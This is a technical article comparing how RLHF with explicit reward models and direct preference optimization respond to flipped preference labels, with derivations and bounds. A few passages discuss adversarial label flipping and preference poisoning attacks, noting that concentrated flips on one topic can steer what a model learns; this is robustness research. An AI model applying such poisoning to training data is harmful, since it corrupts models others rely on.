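# Sensitivity of Explicit Reward Models and Direct Preference Optimization to Label Noise

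## The two training pipelines and what counts as label noise

Developers often train language models on preference pairs in the final stage of training. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label from a person or another model marking which response is better. Two methods of learning from these pairs are widely used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train an explicit reward model, a separate network that scores each response, and then tune the language model to write responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on the labeled pairs.

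Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, say that 20% to 40% of pairs in real datasets are typically noisy, and attribute this to missing expertise, carelessness and social bias. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that 20% to 30% of pairs in popular datasets violate "reward coherence". A violation makes a label doubtful but doesn't prove it wrong. The question is whether the separate reward model in RLHF makes the final language model less sensitive to label errors than DPO does.

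In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO is more sensitive to label noise than an explicit reward model because it overfits its preference pairs. An explicit reward model, they say, learns general preferences and applies them to unfamiliar data, "effectively smoothing out noisy labels". They cite two papers for the smoothing claim, but neither tests it.

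One of the two is *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023), which used small synthetic problems where a policy picks one action for a given state. With 50 preference pairs and neural networks, DPO fell short of the best achievable reward by 0.435, and a method with an explicit reward model fell short by 0.323. The share of wrong labels never varied. The other is *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024), which used meta-learning to train a reward model so that it would carry over to new subject areas. Jia flipped no labels either. When ordinary RLHF and DPO learned from the same source areas in that study, they did equally well on question answering, each beating the human-preferred answers about 57% of the time, averaged over six groups of topics. So the survey treats coping with new prompts and coping with wrong labels as the same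 ability, but its evidence concerns only new prompts.

### From scores to policies

Both pipelines rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how preferences arise. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses, and $r^*(x,y)$ for a response's true reward, which nobody observes. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is then

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

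The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of zero gives even odds, and a margin of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance of being preferred. The model therefore predicts some disagreement even when every annotator is careful.

To train the reward model $r_\phi$, developers choose its parameters $\phi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the response that the label calls better and $y_l$ for the other, the loss over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is

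$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The subscript $w$ records what the label says. It carries no guarantee that the response is better.

The second stage of RLHF treats the language model as a policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over responses, and looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

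Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from it, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes that movement more. The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can reach the same goal without the second stage. Their derivation starts from a known result: the policy that maximizes the objective exactly, for any reward $r$, is

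$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The formula is useless for direct computation, because the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is identical for both responses, so it cancels. What remains, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, is the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy. The DPO loss is $\mathcal{L}_R$ with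 implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

Both losses are $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the explicit or implicit reward margin. DPO also trains a reward model, whose network is the language model itself.

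### One wrong label in each pipeline

Suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" Response A answers 100 °C and response B answers 90 °C. An annotator in a hurry marks B as better, so B enters the dataset as $y_w$ and A as $y_l$.

In RLHF, a training step on this pair raises the reward model's score for B and lowers its score for A. The network uses the same parameters for every input, so the scores of other responses also shift a little, including unlabelled ones. The reinforcement learning stage does not use the pair itself because, as Wang and colleagues note, it takes only the prompts from the dataset. The policy writes its own responses (on-policy sampling) and the reward model scores them, so the annotator's mistake can reach the policy only through those scores. The mistake may have no effect if thousands of correct pairs outweigh it, or if the policy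 never writes anything like B. But if the reward model has learned to slightly favor wrong figures, every factual answer the policy samples gets a distorted score. Wang and colleagues stress the danger that a noisy reward model can pass its errors on to the later stage.

In DPO nothing stands between the label and the policy. Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient for one pair as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

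A step against this gradient directly raises the probability of 90 °C relative to 100 °C in the model that users will query. The loss constrains only the ratio of the two probabilities, and Xiao and colleagues point out that the absolute probability of the chosen response often falls during DPO training.

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front sets the pair's weight in the update. Training normally starts from the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. Suppose the model later learns from other pairs to rate A above B by a margin of 3. The mislabelled pair now has a weight of 0.95, while a correctly labelled pair with a margin of the same size has a weight of 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting, but it gives wrong labels the most weight when the model has learned enough to contradict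 them.

Wrong labels pull the explicit reward model in the same way they pull DPO. The weight depends only on the margin, and both losses are the same function of the margin, so Wang and colleagues apply one gradient analysis to both. Any protection against wrong labels has to come from another part of the pipeline.

RLHF differs from DPO in two ways that could explain a difference in sensitivity to label noise. It scores responses with a network separate from the policy, and it trains on fresh responses instead of stored ones. Li and colleagues help separate these effects by bounding, for the simplified case $\beta = 0$, how far each kind of method can fall short of the best policy. Both bounds contain twice the largest error in the learned reward, plus twice an error from having only finitely many prompts. The bound for methods that reuse the dataset's responses has one more term, for having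 only those few responses to each prompt. Wrong labels affect the bounds through the error in the learned reward, which has the same weight in both. The advantage in the bounds therefore comes from sampling fresh responses, and nothing in them suggests that a separate reward model smooths out wrong labels. These are upper limits, however, and real methods may do better.

### Which bad data count as label noise

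Papers on this subject use "noise" for several defects. Here, label noise means labels that mark the worse response as better, with the responses unchanged. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels that are reversed.

Random flips are the simplest case, and most of the theory assumes them. In the version that Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse, each label reverses with the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, whatever the pair contains. If $p$ is the clean probability that a given response wins, the probability in the noisy data is

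$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.88$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this comes to about 0.73, so the better response still wins most of the time, but by a smaller margin. In ordinary classification, errors can also be more common in one direction than the other, as when annotators label cats as dogs more often than dogs as cats. *ROPO* (2024) explains that this asymmetry does not arise for preference pairs because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, and swapping them swaps the label.

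Experimenters usually create random flips by reversing labels in an existing dataset, and their $\varepsilon$ measures only the reversals they added. The "0% noise" point on a curve therefore still includes an unknown amount of noise from the original labels. If 25% of the labels were already wrong and the experimenters reverse a random 20% of all labels, the share of wrong labels rises to 35%, since some of the reversals correct existing mistakes.

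Real labeling mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across examples. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call the fixed rate ungrounded and replace it with a flip probability for each example. In their model, the annotator first forms a true Bradley–Terry preference, which distraction or another outside influence may then reverse. The chance of reversal depends on the responses' length (long ones tire the reader), their perplexity (text that is improbable under a language model tends to be hard for people too), and the margin between them. If every pair has the same flip probability below one half, the majority of labels on a given comparison is still correct. But a varying probability can exceed one half for some class of pairs, such as very long technical answers, and collecting more labels of that kind then reinforces the mistake. Flips concentrated on close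 calls, however, swap responses of nearly equal worth and should do less harm than the same number spread at random. The practical importance of these patterns is unsettled. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) compared three types of noise and found no significant difference in harm at equal rates.

An adversary can also choose which labels to flip. Xu and colleagues mention malicious alteration of finished annotations as one source of flipped labels, though their model treats it like any other influence. An attacker who wants a particular effect will concentrate the flips where they matter most for it. A few hundred flips on one topic barely change the overall flip rate but may still determine what the trained model learns about that topic. Because $\varepsilon$ measures only the fraction of labels flipped, it is a poor measure of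 the damage from this kind of noise.

A correct label on a poor response is not label noise. If both answers ramble and the annotator picks the one that rambles less, the label is right even though the training material is bad. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, call low-quality items "pointwise noise" and wrong rankings "pairwise noise". Only pairwise noise is label noise in the sense used here. They found DPO fairly robust to pointwise noise, but they tested this by adding poor responses to the earlier fine-tuning data, which shape the reference policy, and left the preference pairs unchanged. The result therefore does not carry over to flipped labels.

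### What "more sensitive" can mean

Researchers measure the damage in different ways, and two methods can change places when the measure changes.

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out, correctly labelled pairs on which a method gives the better response the higher reward. It takes little compute because it requires no text generation, and it applies to both explicit and implicit rewards. However, it covers only stored responses, and a reward model that ranks those well may still inaccurately score the new responses that the policy generates as it is trained to maximize reward.

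Policy quality is closer to what users care about. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues measure it by the loss in average true reward, $r^*(\pi^*) - r^*(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, $\hat\pi$ is the policy learned from noisy labels, and $r^*(\pi)$ is the average true reward of the responses that $\pi$ produces. Nobody knows the true reward outside synthetic problems, so experimenters substitute a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to some fixed alternative.

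Either quantity can also be used to compare a method with itself at different noise levels. If $Q(\varepsilon)$ is a method's score at flip rate $\varepsilon$, its drop due to noise is $Q(0) - Q(\varepsilon)$. A method whose win rate falls from 70% to 60% drops more than one that falls from 55% to 52%, but it is still the better choice at that flip rate. A developer choosing between methods should therefore compare their scores under noise, $Q(\varepsilon)$. The claim that reward models smooth out wrong labels is about the drop, so an experiment that reports only results with noisy labels cannot test it, because the winner may already have been ahead without noise.

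How much the win rate falls also depends on the noise rate at which it is measured. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 0.3, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 0.4. At a noise rate of 0.45, the tuned models still won more than half of their comparisons. Comparing methods at a single noise rate can therefore miss a difference that would appear at another, or lead to a general conclusion based on a range where results are poor.

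### Conditions of a fair test

Both pipelines should train on the same pairs with the same labels reversed. The prompts should also match, because RLHF can use prompts that have no labels. In the neural-network experiment by Li and colleagues, adding twice as many unlabelled prompts as there were preference pairs cut the reward-model method's shortfall from 0.323 to 0.197. There may be good practical reasons to allow extra prompts, but the comparison then partly measures their effect rather than the effect of the labels.

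Both pipelines should also start from the same base model. The reward network is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one added layer that outputs the score. If experimenters use a larger or better pretrained network instead, they measure the effect of that network together with the effect of having a separate reward model. Representation alone can change results substantially. In a simpler experiment by Li and colleagues, giving the policy different input features from the reward raised DPO's shortfall from 0.087 to 0.487 and the reward-model method's from 0.069 to 0.283.

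The effect of label noise also depends on $\beta$. By the closed-form solution above, an error of size $\delta$ in the margin between two responses multiplies their relative odds under the optimal policy by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. An error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 2.7 at $\beta = 0.5$. Either pipeline can look insensitive to noise if $\beta$ is so high that the policy learns little even from correct labels. Wu and colleagues found that the optimal $\beta$ for DPO fell as they added poor responses to the fine-tuning stage, but with 40% of labels flipped, lowering $\beta$ did not restore their DPO models to clean-data performance. A fair test tunes $\beta$ separately for each method and flip rate rather than reusing one value chosen on clean data.

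The same goes for stopping time. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, observe that PPO explicitly applies the penalty for leaving the reference policy throughout training, whereas DPO enforces it only at the optimal solution. Before reaching that solution, a DPO policy can drift in directions that the penalty would have discouraged. Neural networks also tend to learn general patterns first and fit individual wrong labels later, so stopping early can hide sensitivity that a longer run would expose. Training two policies for the same number of steps doesn't bring them to the same point either. After one pass through data with 10% or 30% of labels flipped, Wu and colleagues' DPO policies had moved less far from the reference policy than a policy trained on clean labels. RLHF requires a stopping time for each of its two stages, and some researchers think that stopping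 the reward model early is itself what protects the policy.

The validation set used for this tuning will usually have noisy labels if the training set does. If labels are flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$, a method with true ranking accuracy $a$ scores $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$ against them. This score still rises with $a$, so the better setting wins if the set is large enough. But random flips shrink the measured differences, and at a flip rate of 30%, a five-point lead in true accuracy becomes a two-point lead. When the flips depend on the example, the validation set can favour whichever model has learned the annotators' mistakes.

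## What theory predicts when both pipelines see the same flipped labels

The conditions of a fair test are hard to meet in an experiment, but in theory we can assume them and work out which policy each pipeline produces from the same flipped labels. Under the simplest assumptions, the two policies are identical. The more informative results show which assumption must fail for the policies to differ, and which method then performs better.

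### When flipped labels do the same damage

Assume unlimited preference data, models flexible enough to fit any set of preferences, and a second stage of RLHF that finds the exact optimum. Wang and colleagues derive what random flips do to each method in this setting. The reward-model loss is lowest when the probability that the model assigns to each outcome equals the frequency of that outcome in the labels. The reward model $\tilde r$ learned from noisy labels therefore reproduces the noisy win probability $\tilde p$ defined earlier:

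$$\sigma\big(\tilde r(x,y_1)-\tilde r(x,y_2)\big) = \tilde p.$$

The best DPO policy satisfies the same equation, with implicit rewards on the left-hand side.

If clean labels would favor $y_1$ in a pair 90% of the time, the true reward margin is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. With 20% of labels flipped, $y_1$ is preferred in $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1 = 74\%$ of labels, and the margin shrinks to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. An RLHF policy that is optimal for a reward with this smaller margin, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that finds both responses equally likely, prefers $y_1$ by about 2.8 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 under clean labels. DPO learns an implicit margin of 1.05, which equals the log odds of the two responses under the same $\beta$ and reference policy, so DPO also ends at 2.8 to 1.

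Random flips shrink large margins, such as the one between a good answer and a terrible one, more than small ones. When 20% of labels are flipped, the margin for a 60% preference falls by about 40% (from 0.41 to 0.24), while the margin for a 99% preference falls by about 70% (from 4.60 to 1.35). No learned margin can exceed $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. At 20% flips, this limit is 1.39.

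Whether a user would notice the noise depends on $\beta$ and the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in the example favor the better response by about 3.5 billion to 1 with clean labels and about 35,000 to 1 with noisy labels, so a policy trained on either set of labels will practically never write the worse response. But suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy favors the worse response by 5 to 1. Training on clean labels then puts the better response ahead by 1.8 to 1, while training on noisy labels leaves the worse response ahead by about 1.8 to 1, whether the method is RLHF or DPO.

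Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do not consider label noise in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, but they argue that the two methods diverge in cases like this. They show equivalent objectives only if, for every pair, the reference policy's log odds for the preferred response exceed minus the true margin divided by $\beta$. Below that threshold, they say, DPO improves on the reference policy but need not rank the responses correctly. Training can then stall while the policy still prefers the worse response, because the gradient shrinks as the policy improves.

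Both methods have the same optimal policy, though stalling of this kind may well happen in practice. Suppose the reference policy favors the worse response by 20 to 1, the true margin is 2.20 and $\beta = 1$. The optimal RLHF policy then still favors the worse response, by 20 to 9. DPO fits the same margin relative to the same reference policy, so it reaches the same result. The algebra that Rafailov and colleagues used holds for any reference policy that gives every response some probability. The threshold is therefore where both methods fail to overturn the reference policy's preference. Label noise makes that failure more common. In the running example, clean labels can overturn a preference of up to 9 to 1, but with 20% of labels flipped, the limit falls to 2.8 to 1.

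The distortion is also reversible, in either pipeline. Writing $\tilde m$ for the noisy margin and $a = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, Wang and colleagues recover the true margin as

$$m = \log\frac{e^{\tilde m}-a}{1-a\,e^{\tilde m}}.$$

With $e^{\tilde m} = 2.85$ and $a = 0.25$, the fraction comes to 9, the clean odds. They build this correction into the training loss, and the corrected loss is again the same function of the margin for reward models and DPO. The correction requires the flip rate $\varepsilon$, which nobody knows for a real dataset, so they tune $a$ as a hyperparameter. Knowing $\varepsilon$ would help both pipelines equally.

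In a small simulation in the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy on a single pair whose better response always wins in clean data, with 20% or 40% of labels flipped. With the ordinary loss, the learned probability that the better response wins settled near 0.8 at 20% flips and 0.6 at 40% for both methods, as the algebra predicts. Because the derivation treats each pair separately, it also covers flip rates that vary from pair to pair, including rates above one half. For instance, a 60% flip rate turns a 90% preference into a 42% one in both methods.

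Random flips break the Bradley–Terry model even when the clean preferences fit it perfectly, a complication the derivation leaves out. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and clean labels prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time. Margins add up under the model, so A beats C by 4.39. After 20% random flips, A beats B by 1.05, B beats C by 1.05, and A beats C by 1.34. No set of scores, one per response, can produce these margins, because the first two would require the third to be 2.09. If the dataset compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put A ahead of B by 0.82 and ahead of C by 1.64.

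The two pipelines can still agree on this compromise. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, consider reward models and policies that are "isomorphic", meaning that the reward network can express exactly the same reward functions as the language model can express implicitly. Both methods then minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same reward and, after an exact second stage, the same policy. Shi and colleagues prove this for clean labels, but their argument does not depend on how the label probabilities arose, so it also holds for flipped labels. It holds for a finite dataset too, if each method reaches the minimum of its loss. Any difference in how far the two methods overfit wrong labels must then come from different networks or from stopping before the minimum.

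### What a single flip does to the gradient

The results so far concern the endpoint of training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a similar result for each training step. The paper studies deliberate attacks, but the identity it starts from holds for any flipped label.

They study log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$. Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numbers describing the response, its features, and $\theta$ holds the weights that training adjusts. Let $o$ be $+1$ if the original label favors $y_1$ and $-1$ if it favors $y_2$. Reversing the label changes the gradient of that pair's DPO loss by

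$$o\,\beta\,\big(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)\big).$$

The weights $\theta$ do not appear, so the change is the same at every point in training.

The total harm from a flipped label stays constant during training, even though wrong labels gain weight as the model improves. A flip removes a correct pull and adds a wrong one in the opposite direction, so its harm depends on the sum of the two weights. That sum is 1 at the start of training ($0.5+0.5$) and still 1 at a margin of 3 ($0.05+0.95$). As training goes on, more of the harm comes from the wrong pull and less from the missing correct one.

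A similar identity holds for reward models. If the reward is a linear function of the features, a flip changes the gradient of the reward-model loss by $o\,(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2))$. The factor of $\beta$ is missing because the units differ, since a one-unit change in $\theta$ moves the implicit reward by only $\beta$ units. In both methods, random flips push on average against the features that preferred responses have in common, in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so they do not cancel out across the dataset. This is consistent with the shrinking margins above.

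Yang, Xu and Lai show that for a general policy, such as a neural network, the change is still exact but involves the gradients of the two log probabilities. These gradients vary as the network learns, so the same flip can matter more at one stage of training than at another. They also warn that the identity for reward models does not extend to the final policy, because the effect there depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the penalty and the policy class. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the DPO identity to develop a version of DPO that resists flips.

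### Coverage, and the role of pessimism

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) includes wrong labels from the outset and does find a difference between the methods. In its setting, a privacy mechanism adds random noise by flipping each label with a known probability $\varepsilon$. An adversary can also read the dataset and choose the values of up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels.

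If RLHF uses linear rewards and DPO uses log-linear policies, learning from the labels is the same logistic regression in both pipelines. It predicts the winner from the difference between the two responses' features, and the errors in the estimated weights have the same form in both. With a loss that corrects for the known flip rate $\varepsilon$, random flips multiply the bound on the sampling error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.67 at 20% flips and 5 at 40%. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so matching the bound for clean labels takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

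More data does not remove the adversary's contribution, which grows with $\sqrt\alpha$ in the general case. If the adversary acts after the random flips rather than before them, correcting for the flips also magnifies the effect of the adversary's labels, and the $\sqrt\alpha$ term grows by the same factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. These results do not distinguish RLHF from DPO.

The difference appears when Zhou and colleagues turn the error in the weights into a loss of policy quality. An error matters only if it affects responses that a policy might produce, so the bounds depend on coverage, meaning how well the dataset's responses represent those of a given policy. They measure this with a ratio $\kappa$. For each direction in feature space, they compare how much the policy's responses vary along it with how much the dataset's responses do, and $\kappa$ is the largest ratio over all directions.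 Leaving out factors that are similar for both methods, and writing $E$ for the error in the weights, the bounds are

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\kappa(\pi^\dagger,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;E, \qquad\quad \text{DPO: } \sqrt{\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\kappa(\pi,\pi)}\;E.$$

The RLHF bound depends only on how well the reference policy covers $\pi^\dagger$, the good policy used for comparison, while the DPO bound depends on how well it covers the worst-covered policy in the whole class $\Pi$.

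Suppose every answer in the dataset has fewer than 300 words and the comparison policy also writes short answers. The labels then contain almost no information about 3,000-word answers, and a few wrong labels could make the estimated reward rise with length. The DPO bound is large because the class $\Pi$ includes policies that write 3,000-word answers, whereas the RLHF bound does not depend on those policies. If $\kappa$ is 4 for the comparison policy and 100 for the worst policy in the class, the same wrong labels count five times as much in the DPO bound. In this case, theory does suggest that a reward model could limit the damage from flipped labels.

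However, the RLHF algorithm in this theorem is "pessimistic", unlike the usual one. It keeps a set of reward functions that are compatible with the labels and judges each policy by the lowest value that any of them assigns, relative to the reference policy. A policy that writes 3,000-word answers does badly under this rule because at least one compatible reward function gives such answers a low reward. Ordinary PPO uses a single reward model, and its penalty for departing from the reference policy ignores where that model is uncertain. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyze RLHF with this penalty and without pessimism, and they observe that poor coverage remains a problem for both it and DPO. The advantage in the theorem therefore comes more from pessimism than from having a reward model.

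Both bounds are also upper limits, so a smaller bound for one method does not mean that it will perform better. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that standard DPO cannot avoid its dependence on the whole policy class, so this dependence is not just a weakness of the analysis. The proof does not cover PPO, however. The bounds are also too loose to predict how large the damage will be, because they contain a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. For rewards between −5 and 5, this factor is about 150. An adversary who controls 1% of the labels then adds 15 to the bound before any other constant is applied, although no policy can fall short by more than 10.

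The bounds are more useful for showing that data coverage matters. If the dataset's responses vary enough in every direction of feature space, Zhou and colleagues' RLHF bound holds without pessimism, and the adversary's term grows with $\alpha$ instead of $\sqrt\alpha$. Broad coverage also limits $\kappa$ for every policy in the class, which leaves less room for a difference between the methods.

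### When the reward model and the policy differ in capacity

In practice the two networks are rarely isomorphic. A reward model scores a finished response, while a language model assigns probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their sizes can also differ greatly; Shi and colleagues give the example of a 6-billion-parameter reward model used with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They therefore ask which method produces the better policy when one of the networks cannot represent what it should, measuring a policy by its average true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Their answers assume unlimited clean labels, so any conclusion about label noise has to be inferred from them.

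| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Equal if isomorphic; otherwise either can win |

An example with three responses, adapted from their proofs, shows why. Responses A and B have a true reward of 1, and C has a true reward of 0. The reference policy assigns all three the same probability. C's features are exactly halfway between those of A and B, so any model that is linear in the features must give C the average of A's and B's scores.

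Suppose this restriction applies to the policy. The policy then can't make A and B both likely and C rare, but it can put nearly all its probability on A, which is almost as good if $\beta$ is small. RLHF finds this solution because its unrestricted reward model has learned the correct scores and its second stage searches for the best policy available. DPO instead fits the policy to the pairwise preferences. A and B are tied, so by symmetry the best fit gives them equal probability, which forces C to have the same probability and leaves DPO at the reference policy.

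If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, the same symmetry makes it give all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO, with an unrestricted policy, learns to make C rare.

Shi and colleagues do not add flipped labels, but the equation from the start of this section makes it possible to do so. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value of each policy under the true reward comes out as follows:

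| Restricted network | Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | RLHF | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Policy | DPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reward model | RLHF | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reward model | DPO | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The reference policy scores 0.67. With a restricted policy, RLHF loses its whole advantage at 40% flips because the learned reward is too small to outweigh the penalty for leaving the reference policy. DPO's score drops less under noise, but only because DPO learned nothing even without noise, and RLHF never does worse than DPO. With a restricted reward model, the roles are reversed. In this example, the capacity mismatch determines which method leads, and noise reduces that lead.

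Shi and colleagues tested the clean-label predictions with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using another model's scores as the true reward. They compared RLHF with an online form of DPO, which gathers new labels on the current policy's own responses. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, while online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. Theory also indicates that online DPO cannot outperform RLHF when the policy is too weak, even with fresh responses. If the policy and reward model are limited in the same way, however, online DPO outperforms RLHF on some problems.

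Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's shortfall is the more common one in real language models. To choose each token correctly, a DPO policy has to encode how good the likely continuations are, which depends on both the reward and the reference policy, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished text. If they are right, the usual mismatch favors RLHF, with or without label noise.

Nika and colleagues examine the opposite mismatch, in which no linear reward model fits the true reward exactly. RLHF's bound then includes an error that more data cannot remove, while DPO can shrink the corresponding term by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows. Both papers assume that the labels reflect the true reward. DPO can avoid the limits of a poor reward model but is still vulnerable to label errors, which a more flexible policy will fit more closely.

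### How many labels each method needs

Random flips act much like a loss of data. The factor that Zhou and colleagues derive implies that $n$ noisy pairs give about the same precision as $(1-2\varepsilon)^2 n$ clean ones. A dataset of 10,000 pairs is therefore equivalent to about 3,600 clean pairs at 20% flips and 400 at 40%. If the loss corrects for the flip rate, a method that learns more from a small clean dataset should also cope better with flipped labels. This reasoning is incomplete for the ordinary loss, which also shrinks the margins in a way that more data does not repair.

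Nika and colleagues compare how many labels the two methods need, with no noise beyond the disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model already allows. They use linear rewards with $d_R$ adjustable weights and log-linear policies with $d_P$. Apart from a term that comes from the penalty, and ignoring constants, the shortfall in true reward is

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\quad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

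With 100 weights in each model and $\beta = 0.1$, the formulas give 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO at 1,000 pairs. The two values are equal at 10,000 pairs, and DPO does better beyond that.

Taken literally, this implies that DPO is more sensitive to flips, because replacing $n$ with $(1-2\varepsilon)^2 n$ multiplies the RLHF term by 1.7 at 20% flips and the DPO term by 2.8. But the contrast depends on keeping $\beta$ fixed. Nika and colleagues show that the best $\beta$ for DPO is proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. With that choice, DPO's shortfall scales as $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and flips multiply both terms by the same factor. More basically, if the reward model and the policy use the same features, the two methods are isomorphic and return the same policy from the same data. Shi and colleagues state that both methods need the same number of samples in this linear setting. So when $d_R = d_P$, the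 formulas differ because of how the proofs work, not because the methods behave differently.

The two pipelines can still differ when the reward is simpler than the policy. With 100 weights for the reward, 1,000 for the policy, 10,000 pairs and the best $\beta$, the shortfalls are 0.10 for RLHF and 0.32 for DPO. When 20% of labels are flipped, the shortfalls rise to 0.17 and 0.53. Their ratio is unchanged, but the gap in quality grows from 0.22 to 0.36.

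Shi and colleagues give a more specific reason why rewards might be easier to learn, and it applies even when both models have the same number of weights. They construct a task in which a response consists of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, so most of the correct weights are zero. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. A DPO policy can't, because when it chooses the first token it has to represent

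$$r(a) + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\big[\exp(r(a,b)/\beta)\big],$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for the first token and $r(a,b)$ the reward for the second. The added term averages over everything that might follow, and it can involve all $d$ features. As a result, the squared error in the reward margins can fall to about $k\log d/n$ for the reward model. For DPO it cannot fall below about $d/n$, whatever method one uses to fit the policy.

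Leaving constants aside, this advantage gives a useful but not dramatic saving in labels in practice. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. For a model with 4,096 features, $d$ is then about 1.6 to 2.9 times as large as $k\log d$.

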